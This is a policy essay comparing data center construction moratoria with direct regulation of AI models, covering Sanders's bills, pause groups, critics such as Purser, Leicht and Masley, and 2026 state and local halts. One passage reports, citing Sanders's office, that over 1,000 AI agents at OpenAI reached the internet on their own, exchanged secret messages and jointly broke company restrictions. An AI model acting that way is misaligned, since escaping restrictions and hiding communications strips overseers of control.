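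The claim that a country can always build later can also be disputed. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on a wave of investment that would be very hard to restart after a pause. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) worse than a moderate risk of extinction, since without it everyone alive will die anyway. Few safety advocates would accept that trade. The point about investment is more awkward for them, because much of the money goes to data centers, and a long halt to construction would hurt investors directly in a way that a two-year delay to a grid connection would not.

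Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, raised a different difficulty in a book passage that the forum user williamkiely quotes. Hassabis had refused to sign a 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training. He said that if the world stopped improving AI models for ten years while chips and data centers kept improving, a programmer in a garage would have a computer as powerful as a data center when the pause ended. Hassabis meant this as an argument against a pause, but people who want to slow construction can use it to argue that anyone who pauses the models should slow the hardware as well. A construction ban would only partly achieve this, because chips would keep improving.

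### Hauser's argument from sacrifice

Many safety advocates dislike a construction ban because it is crude. It would stop harmless buildings along with dangerous ones and use electricity policy to fight over something else. *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser, 2026) argues that people who fear human extinction should not be so particular about the method. Hauser directs the Revolving Door Project and had earlier attacked the abundance movement's wealthy backers.

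Hauser argues that in a crisis, people stop asking for precision and want whatever deals with the main problem, almost regardless of side effects. Chemotherapy patients accept losing hair, muscle and white blood cells. In 1812 the Russians burned their own countryside to starve Napoleon's army, even though serfs depended on that land for food. People knock down part of a building to contain a fire. Many safety advocates, and the effective altruists who fund them, believe AI could kill everyone. If they really believe this, Hauser argues, they should be willing to compromise on the policies they would ideally prefer.

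Applied to data centers, the argument has four steps:

1. AI could plausibly cause human extinction, perhaps soon.
2. Halting data center construction would make that less likely.
3. The costs of a halt are tiny compared with extinction.
4. So anyone who believes the first step should support a halt, however crude it is.

Hauser can make this argument without sharing his opponents' fear, because he reasons from their premises. He is also right about the downsides. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% but opposes a moratorium because it would also block some ordinary cloud computing has strange priorities.

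The argument's second step, that a moratorium would work, is the weak one. A grave threat justifies a harsh measure only if the measure works. Doctors give chemotherapy because trials show that it kills tumors, and scorched earth worked because Napoleon's army needed food from the land it crossed. A safety advocate can therefore reject a moratorium in good faith, on the grounds that it would not slow frontier AI much, would push training abroad, or would use up political support that a pause needs more. The same willingness to sacrifice can also support building data centers. The Institute for Progress could ask an environmentalist who fears extinction to accept a gas plant so that the most powerful models stay in a well-guarded American data center.

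Hauser is right about one kind of inconsistency. People who call AI an emergency, but support only measures that require no sacrifice from them or their friends, give others a reason to doubt that it is one. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, voiced that doubt when he accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development", Transformer reports. But lack of enthusiasm for a construction moratorium is poor evidence of coziness, because groups that want to stop frontier AI altogether are not asking for one either.

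### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a national data center moratorium in December 2025, probably the first member of Congress to do so (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). His reasons then included jobs and children's development. On March 25, 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose a moratorium. They call the moratorium "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" that would give democracy a chance to catch up (Sanders's Senate office, 2026, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

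Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate. In June, Food & Water Watch still expected it to be formally introduced in the House "in the coming days" (*500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Transformer gave the bill virtually no chance of becoming law, so it matters mainly as the most detailed attempt to turn the case for delay into legislation.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with about five pages of findings, which mostly quote people who build AI or profit from it. Sanders includes AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, along with predictions of mass unemployment from several billionaires, whose net worth he lists. He then cites industry leaders and scientists who have called for regulation or a pause.

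These quotations support a pause in AI development better than a ban on data center construction. Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would support slowing down only if other countries did the same. The 2023 open letter asks governments for a "moratorium" on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the passage Sanders uses contains no request to stop construction.

Under the bill, a site is an AI data center if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that receive at least 20 kilowatts each. The 20-megawatt threshold is low for frontier AI, since even GPT-4's training reportedly drew more. An inspector can apply this second test without knowing what the computers are for, but that means it would also cover a large, liquid-cooled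 site that had nothing to do with AI. Adjacent buildings under common control count as one site, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting a campus into 19-megawatt pieces.

The bill would stop new construction, projects already under way, and the "upgrading" of existing AI data centers. The ban on upgrading could matter more than the ban on new sites. The bill does not define upgrading, but its definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, so a regulator might treat replacing old chips with new ones as an upgrade. Companies would surely fight that reading in court, but if it held, they could not keep increasing their computing power inside the buildings they already own.

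Under the bill, the halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that ensured all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- The economic gains of AI and robotics benefit workers, through policies that include preventing job losses from AI and sharing the companies' wealth with the public.
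- Any AI data center built or upgraded afterwards does not raise consumers' power bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. It gets no government subsidy, it creates union jobs, and the communities it affects have the power to reject it.

The new laws would also have to contain a provision that expressly ended the moratorium.

Commentators disagree about what this list requires. *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders’s Data Center Bill*, a defense of the bill, counts eight kinds of law and claims that any one of them, such as a ban on subsidies, would end the halt. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* concludes that Congress would have to meet every condition and also repeal the moratorium explicitly. The Center for AI Safety is right, because the word "and" joins the conditions, and "1 or more laws" means only that Congress could meet them all in one law or several. The defense also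 denies that the bill demands protection for the future of humanity, although that phrase is in the first condition.

Congress can repeal any statute by an ordinary vote, so a later majority that wanted data centers could end the halt without meeting any of the bill's conditions. But if Congress did nothing, construction would stay halted under the bill, whereas now it can continue. That would give the industry a strong reason to want AI legislation, which is the leverage supporters of a legal halt seek.

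The conditions for lifting the halt are an odd fit for someone mainly worried about catastrophe. Only the first concerns dangerous models, and it applies to products before release. A company could still train a model it could not control and use it privately for its own research. Even a perfect system for testing models would not lift the halt until Congress had also settled job losses, climate change and union labor. An advocate who wants the longest possible delay might be pleased, but one who wants the tests soon might worry that the other issues would hold them up.

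Under the reporting rules, the secretary of energy would publish quarterly reports on each data center's water, noise, emissions, wages and finances, and could use subpoenas and inspections to verify the information. The required topics do not include how many chips a site holds or what models its owner trains there, which a government would need to know to enforce a pause.

### The export ban and the "closest thing to a pause"

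The bill's most drastic provision is a ban on chip exports. From the day the bill became law, the secretary of commerce would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would lift the moratorium. The ban would also cover re-exports and transfers within such a country. The Center for AI Safety points out that no country has such laws, so the bill would for now ban all American exports of AI chips. Regulators would have to decide which laws count as "comparable."

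The export ban would outlast the moratorium. Even if Congress passed the required laws and American construction resumed, other countries would have to pass comparable laws before they could buy the chips. The sponsors present this as a way to stop a global race, and it also addresses the objection that a domestic ban would move data centers overseas.

Nat Purser's critique in Asterisk, *Pausing isn't policy*, argues that the government should regulate AI directly. In the comments, readers debated how much delaying construction would add. One objected that Purser had written about a construction ban without accounting for the export controls, which made the proposal "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". The reader also argued that American control over chips would erode regardless of what Washington did, and that the ban would give China little extra motive to catch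 up because it was already trying as hard as it could.

Purser accepted the description and conceded that the bill, if it could pass, would slow AI development at least marginally. But she asked why the United States should use its shrinking lead in chips to press other countries to adopt American labor and environmental priorities, when it could use export controls alone as a safety tool.

They also disagreed about what Sanders really cares about. Purser had noted that a February statement of his led with electricity, the environment and jobs, and the reader replied that the March announcement began with the safety of humanity. Both were right about the documents they cited, but the operative text supports Purser's reading, since most of its conditions are about work, power bills and pollution. The Associated Press report *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*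 (Daly, 2026) likewise opened with protections for workers, consumers and the environment.

The reader's claim was fair in the spring of 2026 but soon stopped being true. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders, the moratorium's author, proposed a ban on superintelligence itself in September, so even he was by then offering something closer to a pause.

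### What the pause organizations ask for

Groups campaigning to stop frontier AI do not call for a ban on data center construction in their published proposals.

PauseAI, an activist group with members in more than 15 countries, wants to halt the training of more powerful general-purpose models until people know how to control them. Its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) would have an international agency approve large training runs and would use inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI companies to catch violations. PauseAI also lists two other measures that would slow AI down, a ban on training with copyrighted material and criminal liability for developers, but it does not list a construction ban. For the longer term, it suggests limiting improvements in computing hardware, in case people could one day train a superintelligence at home.

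In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as a means to an end and say PauseAI would back a better one if it appeared. That leaves room for a moratorium in principle, but they distance themselves in tone from the wider backlash. They are wary of the "inflammatory" anti-AI scene and note that parts of the industry are trying to portray local data center opponents as saboteurs or foreign plants. Their view does not bind PauseAI US, which is a separate organization with its own leaders.

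Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the earliest groups to warn about superintelligence, have proposed a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would cap the computing used in any training run, track AI chips and prohibit dangerous research. People would keep access to current AI applications. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presents a similar plan based on MIRI's research, with an international body to enforce it. Both plans mainly limit training and research. Those limits depend on governments knowing where the chips are, and halting data center construction might make the chips easier to track but would not locate them.

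The Future of Life Institute organized both the 2023 pause letter and the later call to prohibit superintelligence, and Sanders quotes both in his bill's findings. But the quoted passages concern training and superintelligence, and quoting them does not show that the institute endorses the bill. Da Rui and Fournes group ControlAI with MIRI as an organization that briefs politicians and drafts rules for frontier AI. Wanting those rules does not make ControlAI a supporter of a construction ban either.

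Organized support for a national moratorium comes mostly from outside the AI safety movement. Supporters include Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, and AAUP, the university professors' association, which endorsed the Sanders bill alongside a nurses' union. Some of these supporters have since moved toward the safety advocates' main demand. In *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, published in November 2026, two members of Food & Water Watch called on political leaders to rein in advanced AI itself (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026).

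## The case for regulating AI models and leaving construction alone

Most of the groups that want to stop frontier AI leave construction out of their demands. Some people who take the same risks seriously openly oppose restricting construction. They think a ban on it is a poor way to control AI and could interfere with better methods. They disagree about what to do instead, and about whether to pause AI at all.

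### From buildings to compute to capabilities

Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, shares many of Senator Sanders's worries about AI. But she objects in Asterisk that his data center moratorium affects AI only indirectly. The government would regulate buildings to limit compute, and limit compute to limit what models can do. Some of the effect could be lost at each step, because companies might build in another country and researchers might find ways to get better models out of the same chips.

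Purser contrasts data centers with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed fairly well because a weapons program depends on rare materials. A data center needs land, electricity, cooling, fiber-optic cable and chips, and of these only the most advanced chips are easy to restrict. She notes that when Singapore paused data center construction, building continued elsewhere in the region.

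She also thinks the moratorium would hit too much ordinary computing, since AI accounted for only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. That figure probably understates AI's share of the computing the ban would affect, because it covers all the data centers then running, while the ban would apply to new ones, which companies are building largely for AI.

Purser then asks what Congress would do with the time a moratorium bought. She would rather it acted on the technology now, and suggests three measures against the dangers of AI:

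- an AI safety institute with the authority to assess risks and require evaluations of frontier models, which would go further than the existing federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI);
- strict export controls on chips, separate from the rest of Sanders's bill;
- legal protection for employees who report dangers to public health or national security.

For workers who lose their jobs to AI, she proposes better unemployment insurance and support for skilled trades.

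These measures are much better aimed than a construction ban, but their effect depends heavily on what happens when a model fails its evaluation. Purser does not say whether her institute could block it. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory evaluations by CAISI on the condition that CAISI cannot approve or block a release, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Under that arrangement, a company could release a model even if the public learned it was dangerous. If the government could block models, and every leading company's next model failed, mandatory evaluation would amount to a pause.

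Of the safety-minded critics, Purser is the closest to the abundance movement. She sees the moratorium as the same opposition to local construction that helped cause the housing crisis and obstructs clean energy. In her view, data centers could be the reliable large customers that new clean power plants and transmission lines need. She points out that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, recently supported a nuclear project for the first time, one that would power a data center.

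But a person can oppose moratoria without being enthusiastic about building. The socialist magazine Jacobin has argued for a halt, but its *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut and says the real challenge is creating democratic oversight of how AI develops.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Other safety advocates oppose the moratorium because they want a treaty against superintelligence, similar in aim to the one MIRI's researchers have proposed. The treaty they want would be much stronger than a moratorium, and inspectors would monitor computing in data centers much as they now monitor nuclear facilities.

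These advocates expect AI companies to adapt to a construction halt by keeping their existing data centers running, spending more on getting better results from the chips they have, and building power plants to be ready when the halt ends. A year without construction might delay frontier models by only a few months. The halt would also do nothing to slow China, whereas a treaty could bind both China and the United States.

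A treaty deals with the danger directly, but it requires rival governments to agree and let inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities. Its supporters accept that this will take years of political work. In the meantime, they would teach legislators about the risks, especially biological weapons, and push for domestic safety rules. They worry that a fight over data centers would use up the political support this work needs.

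### A case against any pause

In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht opposes both a construction moratorium and a pause in AI development. He works on international AI policy and wrote the essay the week after Sanders announced the moratorium bill. He argues that even someone who cares only about catastrophic risk should want AI development to continue, because its present path is unusually favorable and a pause would jeopardize that.

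He identifies three pieces of good luck. First, researchers have discovered the necessary methods about as early as computers could run them. This leaves little compute overhang, meaning unused computing power, or better methods waiting for computing power, that would allow a sudden jump in capability. Progress has to wait for new hardware, which gives people some time to respond to each new risk. Second, several private companies lead the field, so no government or monopolist controls it. Third, democracies control most of the supply chain, so their voters can influence the technology through legislation.

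Leicht fears that an industry restarted after a pause would have none of these advantages. Like wolajacy, he worries that investors might not return. He also worries that authoritarian governments, which now know how important AI is, might take the lead.

Leicht's first piece of luck can also support the other side. If progress has to wait for hardware, slower construction should give people more time to respond. Leicht would presumably answer that better methods would pile up during a halt and create the overhang that the world has so far avoided.

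Events since the spring have also made the present path look less favorable. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Sanders's office, reports that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. It says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. Sanders was promoting a bill, so his office had reason to choose alarming examples. An optimist could say that gradual progress lets companies learn from such failures while they are still survivable. That is a good reason for gradual progress only if the companies do learn from them.

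Leicht's political argument does not depend on his optimism. A pause could pass Congress only with the support of many groups that dislike AI for different reasons, such as lost jobs, pollution or the power of large companies. Most of these groups have bigger lobbies than safety advocates, so Leicht expects safety advocates to lose the provisions they most need in bargaining over the details. Congress might restrict the release of models but not what companies do with them internally, or halt construction without banning chip exports.

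The treaty would be the hardest provision to get. If the United States paused alone, chips, money and researchers would eventually move abroad, and even a single country that refused to join the treaty could attract them. But a treaty takes years to negotiate, and politicians would want a victory before the next presidential primaries. Leicht therefore thinks they would pass the domestic pause first and promise to deal with other countries later, an outcome he considers worse than no pause.

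People who want a treaty could accept this whole argument and conclude only that the treaty must come first. They could also reply that the United States will find it hard to ask other countries to stop if it has shown no willingness to stop itself. Leicht doubts that American example or pressure would get enough other countries to stop.

Leicht's alternative has three steps. Governments first require companies to publish safety information and protect whistleblowers, and hire people who can interpret what governments learn. They then build a closely supervised market of independent auditors. Finally, they write narrow rules to fix the problems the auditors find. This order makes Congress less likely to write detailed rules for a technology it does not understand, but it also puts the binding restrictions last. Leicht thinks the plan could take effect within months to years, which may be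 too slow if the most dangerous models arrive in two or three years.

### A critic who might accept a national moratorium

Andy Masley is an effective altruist who writes about AI's environmental impact, mostly to correct exaggerated claims about data centers. He also worries about advanced AI, and people often ask him why he doesn't leave the exaggerations uncorrected for the sake of safety. He concludes, with much uncertainty, that the backlash against data centers is neutral to somewhat negative for AI safety.

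Masley thinks blocking data centers mostly affects the wrong buildings. Companies train frontier models at perhaps a dozen campuses, usually far from angry neighbors, and he knew of no local campaign that had blocked one of these. Most of the blocked projects would have run finished models for users. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI by less than half a day. Blocking these projects therefore makes AI slower and more expensive for ordinary people while companies continue to train more powerful models. The public then has less experience of what the newest models can do, which he thinks will make them harder to govern.

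Masley also argues that governments can find frontier training as long as it needs a few enormous campuses. If local opposition pushes companies to spread their computing over many smaller buildings, inspection will be harder. This should especially worry treaty supporters, since their plan depends on inspection.

Masley concedes that the backlash might produce good policy if it led to a national moratorium with strict export controls that limited China's ability to catch up. The Sanders bill from March roughly combines the two, though with many other conditions. Masley mainly objects to local and state restrictions, while Purser and Leicht object to the national bill itself. Purser would keep its export controls and drop the rest. Leicht doesn't trust even the export controls, because other countries would eventually build their own supply chains.

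### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

By September 2026, Sanders was proposing to restrict AI directly. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and released its text on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes no halt to data center construction and no conditions about power bills or union labor.

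The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. The first definition is based on general ability, and its wording seems to have changed during September. The early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later text covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The second definition covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

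This difference matters because a ban on AI that matches human ability could apply to models that companies already sell. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and Axios reported that the company's president thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally about as capable as people.

The bill would also immediately pause the development of "advanced" AI, which covers any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. This threshold is low for a frontier company. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach it in roughly three days. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and smaller systems for purposes such as medical research could fall below the threshold.

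The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. The department would watch AI systems for warning signs, such as the ability to help design weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

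This pause fits safety advocates' worries much better than the March moratorium does, because ending it requires only a working regulator, not laws on jobs or climate. The executive branch would therefore have a lot of influence over how long the pause lasted. A president who opposed it could staff the department quickly and approve weak rules, but if Congress refused to fund the department, the pause could last indefinitely.

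The bill leaves construction alone, so a version of Hassabis's objection to a pause applies to it. Companies could keep adding chips during the pause and emerge with the overhang that Leicht is glad to have avoided. They might build less if they were unsure they could use the chips for training, but they would still need data centers to serve customers.

Leicht's prediction about the order of events also applies to this bill. The domestic pause would begin at once, while the government would still have to negotiate the international ban. He also expected safety to get lost among other causes, but nearly every provision of the bill concerns the control of dangerous systems.

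### How people received the bill

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, who said he was speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

Organized safety advocates were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. He had earlier called for a verifiable agreement between President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement,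 but he answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors rapid innovation, rejected the bill the day it was announced. ITIF (2026) argued that a ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits and give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks.

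Supporters of building have two separate complaints about Sanders's bills, and the September bill addresses only one of them. Purser's complaint about blocked infrastructure does not apply, because the bill lets construction continue. In an op-ed against the March moratorium, Chris Koopman and Frazier, who also support building, objected to slowing AI itself. They argued that pausing data centers is the same as pausing AI, and that it gives politicians control over progress without gaining any time for safety. They would have at least as much reason to oppose the September bill, which pauses AI openly. Someone who wants fast permits for clean energy and homes but has no strong view about frontier AI could support the bill.

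### Whether model regulation is any likelier to pass

Critics often call the moratorium politically hopeless, but the strongest alternatives have the same problem. Cappelletti thought the superintelligence ban was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives also saw the ban as a priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates, so they were partly looking ahead to 2028.

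The Trump administration opposed new regulators of this kind. In early September, all the G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating regulatory bodies specifically for AI. Two senior American officials co-hosted the effort, according to Forkast. Trump had signed an executive order in June that created government testing of frontier models, but the testing was voluntary.

More modest bills have had support from both parties but have not become law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that did not comply. The latest action listed in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is the bill's referral to a committee in September 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn, another Republican, included a similar testing program in a broader bill,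 according to a summary from her office. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill on AI agents the same day Sanders announced his ban, but its guidelines would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams.

Representative Brad Sherman consulted Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, on another alternative. Yet the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Sherman's office, describes any future pause as unlikely.

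The best test of Leicht's approach was the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a draft in June 2026. It would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it license independent auditors. Every frontier developer would have to hire one to judge whether the company's precautions were adequate and whether the company followed them. The draft did not require companies to obey the auditors, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

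In exchange, the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Transformer called it the best AI safety bill yet, but reported that many safety groups opposed it, House Democrats planned to fight it and Republican leaders were skeptical. Leicht supported it because he thought waiting for a better bill would waste time. If even this compromise had so little support, Congress is not close to passing the stronger rules that would make a pause unnecessary.

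Earlier in the year, Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, had criticized the moratorium bill as badly designed, but he also called it "optimistic, if not naive" to count on strong technical regulation. He thought populist anger at AI might be the only way to get catastrophic risk onto the agenda.

States have done more. California and New York have transparency rules for frontier developers, and Illinois lawmakers passed a bill that requires audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans. But moratoria can advance in states too. New York's legislature passed a one-year halt to data centers the same week Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. In four other states, though, labor unions helped defeat restrictions.

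A state law on models probably does more for safety than a state ban on construction. A company that wants customers in Illinois has to follow Illinois's rules wherever it trains its models, but it can avoid a construction ban by building in another state. Once a company has paid for an audit, everyone also benefits from the findings. Model regulation has these advantages even if its strongest versions are as unlikely to pass as a national moratorium.

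That advantage depends on states keeping the power to regulate. The Great American AI Act would take away much of that power for three years in exchange for federal audits that might be weak. Counties would still control their zoning under the act, so local friction would continue. A safety advocate who gives up on friction in favor of model regulation is therefore trading a small existing delay for rules that Congress has not yet passed.

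## Whether blocking data centers slows frontier AI

State and local opposition surely delayed some data center construction in 2026. New York and Texas stopped issuing environmental permits to large data centers, at least a hundred towns and counties passed their own halts, and in November voters sided against data centers in almost every local ballot measure. Safety advocates care specifically about how soon companies can train more capable models. The delays may have little effect on that timing, because a developer who loses one site may build on another, and most data centers never train a frontier model.

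### Halts in New York, Maine and Texas

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state with a data center moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). State officials are to work out new rules during the pause. Because the order works through permits, a developer who already had them could presumably keep building, although Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026) described the order as a pause on all construction of massive new data centers.

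Maine nearly became the first state to bar permits for data centers. Its legislature voted for a ban lasting until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it made no exception for one project with strong local support.

Texas matters far more because developers want to build so much there. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had courted the industry a year earlier, told regulators to stop approving data center connections to the state's main grid until they had audited every project requesting one. Webb (2026) reported in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that projects totaling 474 gigawatts were waiting, more than five times the most power the grid had ever delivered at once.

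Much of that queue was speculative. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) notes that only 28 of 377 companies answered when the state asked for details of their plans. Officials thought that up to 200 gigawatts might qualify for the first batch of approvals, and that 65 gigawatts of this was most likely to exist by 2032. BNEF, Bloomberg's energy research firm, warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The audit covered 250 to 300 projects, and the Washington Examiner's *Abbott's data center construction pause will take 'several months'* reported a wait of several months.

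The freeze was milder than these numbers suggest. The law firm Linklaters notes that data centers already running could keep operating. Another law firm, Pillsbury, reports that on August 20 regulators let the grid operator, ERCOT, proceed with a modified version of its approval process during the audit. On ERCOT's schedule, the freeze would last about four months. ERCOT expected to finish the audit in December and to approve no large data center before the November election, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

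On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, predicted that he would relent right after the election. He lost to her on November 3, and ten days later his office notified the agency that the halt was over. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the agency was issuing permits again by November 16. The halt lasted eight weeks. Hinojosa has pledged a new moratorium when she takes office in January, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026).

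### Local bans and the November vote

By late July, Brookings counted at least 100 localities with moratoria and at least 15 states that had considered one. Most of these places had little data center construction to stop. Loudoun County in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, is an exception. Its board voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline in the trade publication DCD.

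On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local data center measures, 21 of them in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Trapnell (2026) found in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters backed restrictions everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Mahoney (2026) reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures, and that 77% of voters chose the side opposed to data centers.

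Not all of these votes imposed a ban. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes advisory questions and votes on the zoning of single sites. Under a measure in Wisconsin, developments that cost more than $450 million can go ahead only if voters approve them. The Ohio measures were stricter. Granville, Urbana and Piqua banned data centers outright, while Defiance and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, which is far too little power to train a frontier model today.

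But a ban delays construction only if a developer was going to build there. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, notes that some towns voted down an actual project, while others acted in advance after seeing what happened to their neighbors. An advance ban in a town that no developer had chosen does not delay AI companies for now, although it leaves them one fewer place to build later.

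The elections for governor could have a bigger effect than the local measures. Besides Hinojosa, Ruddock lists the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine as supporters of a statewide pause. Georgia is one of the main centers of new construction, so a halt there would affect many more projects than the halt in New York.

### What developers cancelled and what they moved

The largest estimate of blocked capacity is 38 gigawatts. Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* attributes this estimate to Bernstein Research, an investment research firm, and says the total was about 26 gigawatts a year earlier. The article compares the 38 gigawatts with only 15 gigawatts operating in the United States, which makes it sound as though local opposition had stopped most of the industry's growth.

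The 38-gigawatt figure is probably less dramatic than it seems. The article also says that 11% of planned capacity is "stranded" and that the worldwide pipeline is 338 gigawatts. Eleven percent of 338 is about 37, so the 38 gigawatts may well be a global figure wrongly presented as an American one. Live in the Future also acknowledges that Bernstein did not separate canceled projects from those that relocated to more receptive places.

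Developers have abandoned some projects. The Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia, a $100 billion plan for 2,100 acres of data centers, ended when the developer QTS withdrew its last appeal. In Henderson County, Texas, a developer dropped plans to buy land after Abbott called for a ban on data centers in rural neighborhoods, according to The Daily Signal's *Abbott Orders Audit of Texas Data Centers, Pausing Future Grid Connections* (2026). In both cases, the companies may have then put their money into other sites.

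People on opposite sides of the debate agree that much of the blocked construction moves to other locations. Depp, who opposes moratoria on free-market grounds, writes that a prohibited facility "simply goes elsewhere". Schrager, in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth*, calls a state's control over data centers largely an illusion, because another state will build them. The AI Now Institute makes the same point in its case for a federal moratorium. Masley has the impression that big AI companies mostly leave rather than fight local opposition, since other counties usually compete for the projects.

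This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sides have a reason to believe that projects can move easily. Opponents of moratoria want to show that local bans are futile, and the AI Now Institute wants to show that only a federal ban would work. None of them gives a count of projects that moved. The lack of a count also weakens the opposite claim. ITIF (2026) warned that New York's order risked slowing America's AI future, but that could be true only to the extent that other states do not build the data centers New York turns away.

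Moving also takes time. A developer can't transfer its place in one utility's queue to another's, and may have to start again with studies, zoning and air permits. A company that holds options on several sites loses much less time. So companies may eventually rebuild nearly all the blocked capacity, but much less of it within a year.

### Where companies train frontier models

Masley believes that local opposition has not stopped any of the dozen or so frontier training campuses. None of the halts and votes of 2026 clearly contradicts this, but it is one well-informed person's impression, not the result of a survey.

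Training sites are hard to block because their owners can choose from many locations. The sites need electricity and empty land, and Masley points out that all the data center buildings in the country in 2028 will cover about as much ground as Disney World. A company can pick a thinly populated place where officials want the investment. Meta is building its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, where the utility Entergy projects that serving the site will bring Entergy's customers $2.65 billion in benefits over 20 years. Entergy profits from the deal, but local officials can still cite its projection to voters.

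Two other campuses are closer to residents who oppose them. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus in Memphis, where residents feared pollution from its gas turbines. A community group began monitoring the air itself, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued. Masley argues that companies train models far from people who would object. He names Colossus as the exception, but he does not count the opposition there as a success.

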